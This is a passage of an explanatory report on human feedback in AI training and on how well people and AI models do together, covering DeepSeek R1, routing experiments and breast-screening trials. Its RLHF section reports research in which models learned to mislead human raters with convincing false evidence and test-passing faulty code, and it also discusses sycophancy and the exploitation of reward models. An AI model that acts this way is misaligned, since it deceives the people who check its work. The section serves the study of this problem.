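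R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the starting model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied similar reinforcement learning and further training.

| Test | R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | Examples only | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
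|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Comparing R1-Zero with the third version comes closest here to testing the effect of the examples. The third version was better at following instructions and coding but scored lower in mathematics and science. It also received a reward for sticking to one language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people preferred the more readable result.

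Later stages of R1's training used more synthetic data. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek had the model generate about 600,000 examples of reasoning and kept only correct ones. DeepSeek also added about 200,000 examples for other tasks, which it either reused from an earlier model's fine-tuning data or generated with that model. A language model even produced the preference data for helpfulness, by comparing 66,000 pairs of answers.

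Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, R1-Zero started with a great deal of human knowledge. Its starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books, including large amounts of mathematics and code. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also supplied material for the answer keys and tests. Guo and colleagues claim only that, given such a starting model, hard questions and a reliable way to check answers matter more than large-scale human annotation.

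Checks have to be reliable because the model learns whatever earns the reward. Training on faulty tests like those in SWE-bench would teach the model to write code that passes them, even if the code is wrong. Checking only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

Where no automatic check exists, developers have to rely on people's judgement or on a reward model that imitates it. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5% with no improvement in accuracy.

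In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. For the stories, they tried one reward model based on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site and another based on judgements specific to this task. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

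Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers about stories, with three minutes for each answer and access to the story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely improved.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
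| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model gave more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's, so laziness doesn't explain why their tests missed the faults.

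Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models were never given the stories, so these models could reward an answer for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

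Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. Because they had also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, they ran another version that kept those changes but cut the stories short again. That model learned little beyond guessing, which suggests that most of the improvement came from seeing the full story.

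The replication covered one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judging, so it doesn't challenge the finding that people with access to the story approved more of the original model's wrong answers. Wen defended the missing text as realistic, since human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking answers, and that Wen's paper didn't mention the restriction. Their criticism means the original figures are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. Together, the experiments suggest that feedback improves accuracy when whoever gives it can check the answer. Otherwise, it may only make answers more persuasive.

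DeepSeek had a similar problem with reward models. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training could lead the model to exploit faults in the reward model. It didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks at all.

Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes, is another way to win approval without being right. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or long. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from ordinary users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgements. Users may not know whether the answers they rate are correct, but developers can give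 annotators instructions, sources and time to check.

### Where human input is still worth paying for

Human input is most useful when software can't check the answer. DeepSeek used human annotation to create training data for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, and limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps. People can also write tests or answer keys so that software can check the answers. This may help more than writing another example solution, because one good test can score thousands of attempts.

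New domains also need human input, because a model generating data has no good examples to imitate. OpenAI had to ask contractors to write the first requests for InstructGPT, since few customers were yet giving GPT-3 instructions of that kind. Only two of Ashok and May's eight datasets were certain to be absent from GPT-3.5's training data, so a hospital with private records may get less from synthetic data than their averages suggest. Human-written documents can sometimes be enough, however. *It's All Training* uses its method to adapt a model to telecommunications and reports a significant improvement on tests in that field.

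The evidence is less clear for subjective tasks. Ashok and May cite a study of text classification in which synthetic data became less useful as the task became more subjective. But GPT-5.2's labels for hostility towards immigrants were about as useful as those of human workers, although people had written the comments it labelled. Developers who want a model to match a particular group's preferences need to ask members of that group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT learned the preferences of their contractors and researchers, who can't represent everyone who uses the model. Replacing the contractors with a language model would cost less, but the preferences would then come from whoever trained that model.

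## How often do a person and a model together beat both?

A person and a model together usually do better than the person alone, but they rarely beat the better of the two. They often could, because people and models make partly different mistakes, but it is hard to tell which of them is right in each case. In recent experiments with language models, the best methods for doing this raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most across all questions.

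### Two famous successes

In 2016, Dayong Wang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1. The network scored 0.925, and a pathologist who read the same slides independently scored 0.966. Combining their ratings gave 0.995.

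A White House report later that year presented these results as error rates of 7.5%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and the numbers became popular evidence that people and AI work best together. Each number is the gap between an AUC and 1, not the share of slides misread. The study also had only one pathologist, who never worked with the network. The researchers combined the two sets of ratings afterwards by calculation, so the result doesn't show how well a pathologist would do after seeing the network's answer.

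The advantage didn't last. The slides came from a competition whose results were published in 2017, and the best algorithm scored 0.994 on its own, almost as high as the earlier combination.

The other famous case is freestyle chess, in which players may use any help, including computers. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. They ran chess programs on three computers, compared the suggestions and chose which lines of play to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse method.

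One tournament can't establish a general rule, and chess programs have since become much stronger than any person. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can spend days consulting programs about each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so anything the players still add to the programs rarely shows in the results.

### When a combination can win

Whether a person and a model together can beat either alone depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions. Most involve judgements people make when overseeing AI, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three online workers answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The table compares the committees with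 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A router that chooses between the two answers can affect accuracy only on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one party is right. An oracle router, which always picks the right party on those questions, reaches 49.8 + 28.2 = 78.0%, 12.7 points better than the AI alone. In general, the oracle's gain over the better party equals the smaller of the two "only one is right" figures, here 12.7% and 15.5%.

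A real router will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it picks the right party on a share p of the questions that only one party answers correctly, its accuracy is (49.8 + 28.2p)%. To beat the AI's 65.3%, p must be higher than 15.5/28.2, or about 55%.

| How often the router picks the right party when only one is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45% (same as always using the committee) | 62.5% |
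| 50% (tossing a coin) | 63.9% |
| 55% (same as always using the AI) | 65.3% |
| 70% | 69.5% |
| 90% | 75.2% |
| 100% (oracle) | 78.0% |

The oracle's accuracy is a ceiling only for methods that choose between existing answers. A person who discusses a case with a model may reach an answer that neither had at first, or abandon a correct answer that both had.

### How shared mistakes lower the ceiling

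If the committees and Sonnet made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of the questions, and an oracle router could reach 87.0%. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%. Shi and colleagues call this nine-point difference the excess joint error. It lowers each of the "only one is right" figures by the same amount, so two equally accurate parties can add little to each other if they fail on the same questions. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for everyone, and some from wrong reference answers, which make two correct answers look like a shared mistake.

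A person can be a better second opinion than another model. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation between the committees' results and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. An oracle choosing between the two models' answers would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for an oracle choosing between one model's and a committee's. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

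Some of these corrections didn't require human insight. One dataset asks which of four statements about a culture are true, and 1,141 of its 1,227 questions have exactly one true statement. Among the questions where Sonnet marked several statements as true, only the committee was right on 96 and only Sonnet was right on 23. Those 96 are almost a fifth of all the questions that only the committee got right. Telling Sonnet that usually only one statement is true might have fixed many of them without asking anyone.

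In 2022, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied when combining a person's judgement with an AI's is more accurate than either alone. Their statistical model treats the person's confidence and the AI's confidence as noisy, partly correlated evidence, and uses both to calculate the most probable answer. They applied it to photographs, obscured by visual noise, that both people and neural networks had classified. The combination could beat both parties even when one was more accurate than the other, provided the gap was small enough. The more closely the two parties' confidence was correlated, the smaller the gap had to be.

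As a simplified example, suppose a case has two equally likely answers, and an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. Each reports how strong the evidence looks, with random errors that follow a bell curve. The table shows how accurate the best possible weighting of the two reports would be.

| Correlation between the two parties' errors | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% |
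| 0.3 | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.4% |
| 0.66 | 90.0% (no gain) |

### Learning when to ask a person

Many labelling projects send people the cases on which the AI is least confident, but this ignores how likely the person is to be right. A router needs to compare that with the AI's chance of being right. If the AI has a 60% chance and the person 55%, the router should keep the AI's answer, but if the chances are 90% and 97%, it should use the person's.

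Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and looked at the questions where no more than three of the answers agreed. When Sonnet was uncertain in this way about a cultural question and only one party was right, the committee was right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles under the same conditions, the committee was right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

In a method called learning to defer, developers give the model the extra option of passing a case to a person. Training penalises the model for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The model therefore learns to keep the cases where it is more likely than the person to be right, and can specialise in those that people find difficult.

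To train such a system, developers need a person's answers on many cases as well as the correct answers. Shi and colleagues point out that most of this research has used weak models on narrow tasks, such as predicting income. It also usually treats a person's ability as fixed, even though practice and AI assistance can both change it.

When the person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, they act as the router. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what complementarity then requires for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that when the person's first answer and the AI's answer agree, the final decision is the same. The combination then beats both parties if, and only if, two conditions hold:

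1. When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
2. When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The first condition makes the combination better than the AI alone, because the combined decisions differ from the AI's only when the person overrules it. The second makes it better than the person alone, because the combined decisions differ from the person's only when the person defers to the AI. Neither condition depends on how accurate the person and the AI are overall. Campagner and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a rule based only on overall accuracy generally can't achieve complementarity.

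They then checked seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors answered first, saw the AI's answer and decided again. In one set, on knee scans, doctors overruled the AI 440 times but were right only 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In another, on bowel growths, doctors overruled the AI 1,205 times and were right 954 times. Their accuracy rose from 77% unaided to 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

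The combination beat both the doctors and the AI in three of the seven sets. In those three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues describe those four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the data don't show that this is why the combination failed to beat both. A more accurate AI also makes fewer mistakes, so doctors who overruled it as often as they would a weaker one would be wrong to do so more often. In five of the sets the AI was simulated, and one of the three successes involved only seven doctors and twelve images.

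### The average across 106 experiments

The same pattern appears in the much larger meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so they produced 370 results in total.

The experiments used different measures of performance, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much scores typically vary), with a small correction for studies with few participants. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the two averages differ by five points.

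| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
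| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If the standard deviation were ten points, adding the AI would raise people's accuracy by about six points on average, but the combination would still be about two points less accurate than the better of the two alone. These averages don't show what share of combinations beat both.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the start. Where people were better, the combination beat both. Splitting the difference between their answers can't explain this, because it would always put the combination's performance between theirs. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

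This is useful to an organisation whose staff outperform its software, but less so if the software is already better. Software can also overtake the people it works with as it improves, as happened with the lymph-node slides.

The result for creative work is weaker than some summaries imply. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article for managers, reports that combinations did better at creating content. They did significantly better on these tasks than on decision tasks, but their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, based on only 34 results, could still be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits collaboration because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail.

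Dividing a task in advance, so that the person and the model each do the part they are better at, might help with decisions too. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their average g was +0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to tell whether it works.

The −0.23 average may not hold for a new system. Differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for almost 98% of the variation in results, so a particular combination may do much better or worse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's leading language models. Current models can explain, search and revise, which might make them better partners, but they are also more often the stronger party, which in this data was associated with losses from combining the two.

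Vaccaro and colleagues list other limitations. Laboratory tasks may not resemble the way organisations use AI, and the analysis excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. They also found signs that researchers are more likely to publish studies in which AI helps people, so the +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better party. But that comparison could slightly understate how well the pair does, because its baseline is the higher of two measured scores, which is more likely to include some luck.

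Average accuracy can also hide what matters most in practice. In medicine or bail decisions, a person may be worth including if they prevent a few very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy falls slightly. On the other hand, Ferrario and colleagues observe that a combination counts as complementary however small its gain and however much time it takes. A combination can also be more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups of people.

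### A small gain with a stronger model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a language model that was much more accurate than the people it worked with. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers questions on science, general facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

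The best routers reached 69.3%. One of them used the workers' answer only when the workers' confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain could easily be luck.

Routing could improve accuracy so little because, as the two-by-two table shows, the workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The two accuracy figures imply that the model was right and the workers wrong on about 28%. To match the model's accuracy, a router would have to pick the right party on about 76% of the questions where only one was right, compared with 55% in Shi and colleagues' data. The routers therefore used the model's answer on 93 to 99% of questions.

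The model's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were right. On the questions about deception, it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right (AUC around 0.5).

Xu and colleagues then looked at the 122 test questions on which the model was least confident, where a person should be most useful. Workers answered 28.4% of these correctly without help, and the model answered 37.7%. When workers saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they got 38.3% right, which is less than one question more than the model. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

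Another method broke each question into parts and asked people only about the parts the model was unsure of. It helped with facts and long texts, but not with deception. For example, the model divided a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues did find some evidence of complementarity on these difficult questions. When they analysed each worker's answers separately, routing between the worker and the model was significantly more accurate than either alone, with or without help. The gain was no longer significant when they used majority votes. The workers weren't experts, and experts might have caught more of the model's mistakes in science.

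### When help removes useful disagreement

Shi and colleagues tested similar kinds of help. In the first, workers saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage workers from simply choosing the one with the highest confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the worker.

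Overall accuracy barely moved. Committees scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. But the questions they got right changed considerably:

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |

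The gains and losses from the help roughly cancel out for someone who uses the committee's answer alone, since the committees were almost as accurate as before. But the help made the committees much less useful for catching Sonnet's mistakes. The share of all questions on which only the committee was right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the oracle's ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

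On questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the workers who chose a suggestion chose the right one. Gemini's breakdown often left people with little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

In one example, a trading program buys shares after receiving inside tips, then tells its manager that the tips played a part. The reference answer is that the message is not deceptive, and all three unassisted workers agreed. Sonnet's suggestions favoured "deceptive", and all three workers who saw them chose that answer, though they were less confident than the unassisted workers. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this question to people, but that would have corrected the mistake only if they hadn't seen the suggestions.

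The effect varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions. Web access explains part of that fall. The version of Sonnet that wrote the suggestions couldn't search the web, while the version used for comparison could, so some workers may have seen worse answers than those in the comparison.

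Shi and colleagues also can't be sure that the help caused the changes. They recruited separate groups of workers for each condition and have no record of assigning them at random. They tried each kind of help with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the help from that of the model. But both comparisons show a large fall in corrections, and Xu and colleagues' workers also benefited mainly when the model was right.

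These effects are easy to mismeasure. In an early analysis, Shi and colleagues accidentally included older responses from unassisted workers, which gave some unassisted committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so help appeared to reduce accuracy. On the cultural questions, their software also discarded 26% of the unassisted workers' answers because of formatting, but almost none from workers using Gemini's breakdown. This error accounted for most of the breakdown's apparent advantage on those questions. They corrected both errors before publishing.

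### Why routers gained so little

For routing, Shi and colleagues measured a model's confidence in four ways, such as asking for it directly or checking how often five answers agreed. They tried three rules for choosing between the model and the committee. The first chose whichever was more confident, the second used the committee whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and the third used both confidence scores to predict how likely each was to be right. Different datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people and models gave 260 combinations.

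On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better party alone, even though Shi and colleagues chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which favoured routing. The average counts small and large datasets equally. When they pooled all the test questions, the best rules for pairing Sonnet with unassisted committees beat Sonnet by about one point, out of a possible gain of 12.

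Confidence was too weak a signal to do much better. Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and Gemini's with 0.68. Agreement among the committee's three members had an AUC of only 0.64. Developers often calibrate confidence scores, adjusting them so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration makes a model's scores easier to compare with a person's, but it doesn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

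Some rules hardly used the committees. With Gemini, the rule based on predicted correctness always chose the model, so it missed all 418 questions on which only the committee was right. The threshold rule chose the committee on 54 of 3,163 questions. Other rules failed because the model was consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the router kept it even though the committee was right.

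Routing questions by type didn't improve accuracy either. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings, such as sending cases of social manipulation to people, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. This routing was about one point less accurate than the model alone, which could be chance. Classifiers that used the internal activity of a small open model helped on only some datasets.

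Giving workers Gemini's breakdown before routing made them more confident, so the router used their answers more often. This combination was 0.5 points less accurate than the one using unassisted workers, although the true difference could be zero.

Shi and colleagues' data probably overstate how much a person and a model could gain by working together on ordinary tasks. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would leave nothing to improve. They most often rejected datasets because models already did too well, scoring about 96% on two of them. Suppose a model scores 96% on a task, and a person is right 80% of the time, including on half of the cases the model gets wrong. A perfect system for choosing between their answers would score only two points higher than the model. A real one would have to choose correctly in 90%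 of the cases where only one of them is right just to match the model.

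## What have trials of doctors working with AI found?

Doctors usually perform better with AI than without it. But in most of the diagnostic trials that also tested the AI alone, the AI did better than the doctors using it. The two largest breast-screening studies show that AI can improve a programme run by radiologists, but they had no group in which AI worked alone, so they don't show how much accuracy the radiologists add to the AI.

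Medicine has the best evidence on this question because medical researchers often run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new method. Any other differences between the groups should then be due to luck. In cancer screening, researchers can also check many answers against tissue samples instead of another doctor's opinion.

### How an AI score decides who reads a mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

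1. Software called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without help and then with the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

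In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In both groups, the second reader could see what the first had decided.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's risk scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial changed both the number of radiologists reading each mammogram and the information they had, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

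### What MASAI measured

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two groups. They published the results in three stages. The first was a safety check on about 80,000 women, to make sure that using fewer readers wasn't causing radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the trial continued.

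*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

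| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

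Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so an increase is also possible. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, given the saving in work, and the result rules out an increase that large.

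Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed undiagnosed under standard screening until at least the next screening, which for most women is 18 months to two years later.

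Finding those cancers early may save lives, but some might be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, so they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

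According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was then the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. It used one type of X-ray machine, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre, so other programmes may get different results.

### What MASAI can't show about the radiologists

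MASAI had no AI-alone group, so it could show augmentation (radiologists doing better with AI than without it) but not complementarity (the two together doing better than either alone). Lång and colleagues write that the unchanged false-alarm rate emphasises the importance of leaving the final decision to radiologists. They may be right, but the trial didn't test letting the software decide, because radiologists made the final decision in both groups.

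The safety check gives a rough idea of what the radiologists contributed. In its AI group of 39,996 women, they recalled 861 and found 244 cancers. The software had given a score of 10 to 2,875 women, including 208 of the 244 with cancer. Recalling only those 2,875 women would have missed 36 of the cancers the radiologists found and raised more than four times as many false alarms.

A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. The software marked 490 women as extra high risk, and 136 of them had cancer. If it had recalled only the 861 women with the highest scores, it would have found between 136 and 208 of the 244 cancers, so by this measure the radiologists made screening considerably more accurate.

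However, this calculation favours the radiologists, because it counts only cancers in women they had recalled. They dismissed 301 of the 490 extra-high-risk cases, and any cancers among those women would appear only in later follow-up. The radiologists also knew about symptoms, such as lumps, which prompted some of the recalls. A fair test would need a separate group in which the software alone determined who was recalled.

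Researchers can test software alone on old mammograms whose outcomes they know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUC of 0.928 for a newer version of a commercial model, close to the figures for other systems. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, and the older one to 87.1%. In a workflow like MASAI's, that change alone would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read. But an AUC doesn't show how many women the software would recall or how many cancers it would miss at a particular cut-off.

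### The German screening study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a larger, non-randomised comparison of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram in both the AI and comparison groups, so the AI didn't replace a reader.

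The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a "safety net" alert with the suspicious area marked and a prompt to reconsider.

Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues put a mammogram in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. The groups therefore differed from the start. The software tagged 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, for example, compared with 53.3% in the other group. They adjusted the results for this difference and for which radiologists had read each mammogram.

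| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI, a statistically significant increase, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the difference in detection was less than half as large, and radiologists recalled more women with AI. The researchers tested their method on a comparison where AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so there could still be a sizeable bias.

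Most of the extra cancers were also in situ (about 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000), and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The study reported detection and recalls but not interval cancers. Its authors included staff from Vara, which makes the software.

This study reports more detail than MASAI on which mistakes the radiologists and the software each corrected. After accepting safety-net alerts, radiologists found 204 cancers, though the other reader might have caught some of these anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. To find these, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer.

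Eisemann and colleagues then modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. So human reading of these mammograms found very few extra cancers and caused many false alarms. This was a calculation, not a trial, and it assumed that radiologists would still read all the other mammograms.

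The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of past mammograms in which the AI decided the clearest cases and radiologists decided the uncertain ones. This did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone, which is evidence that they complement each other, though it comes from old records instead of live screening. The ScreenTrustCAD study instead used AI as a third reader that could send a mammogram to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading.

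Sánchez describes a prospective trial in which software, working without a specialist, screened 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina. It caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the people without such damage. The trial does not show whether adding a specialist would have made the screening more accurate.

### Diagnosis from written cases

Unlike a screening radiologist, who looks for one disease, a doctor diagnosing a patient from a case history first has to think of the right disease. Language models might help by suggesting diseases the doctor hasn't considered.

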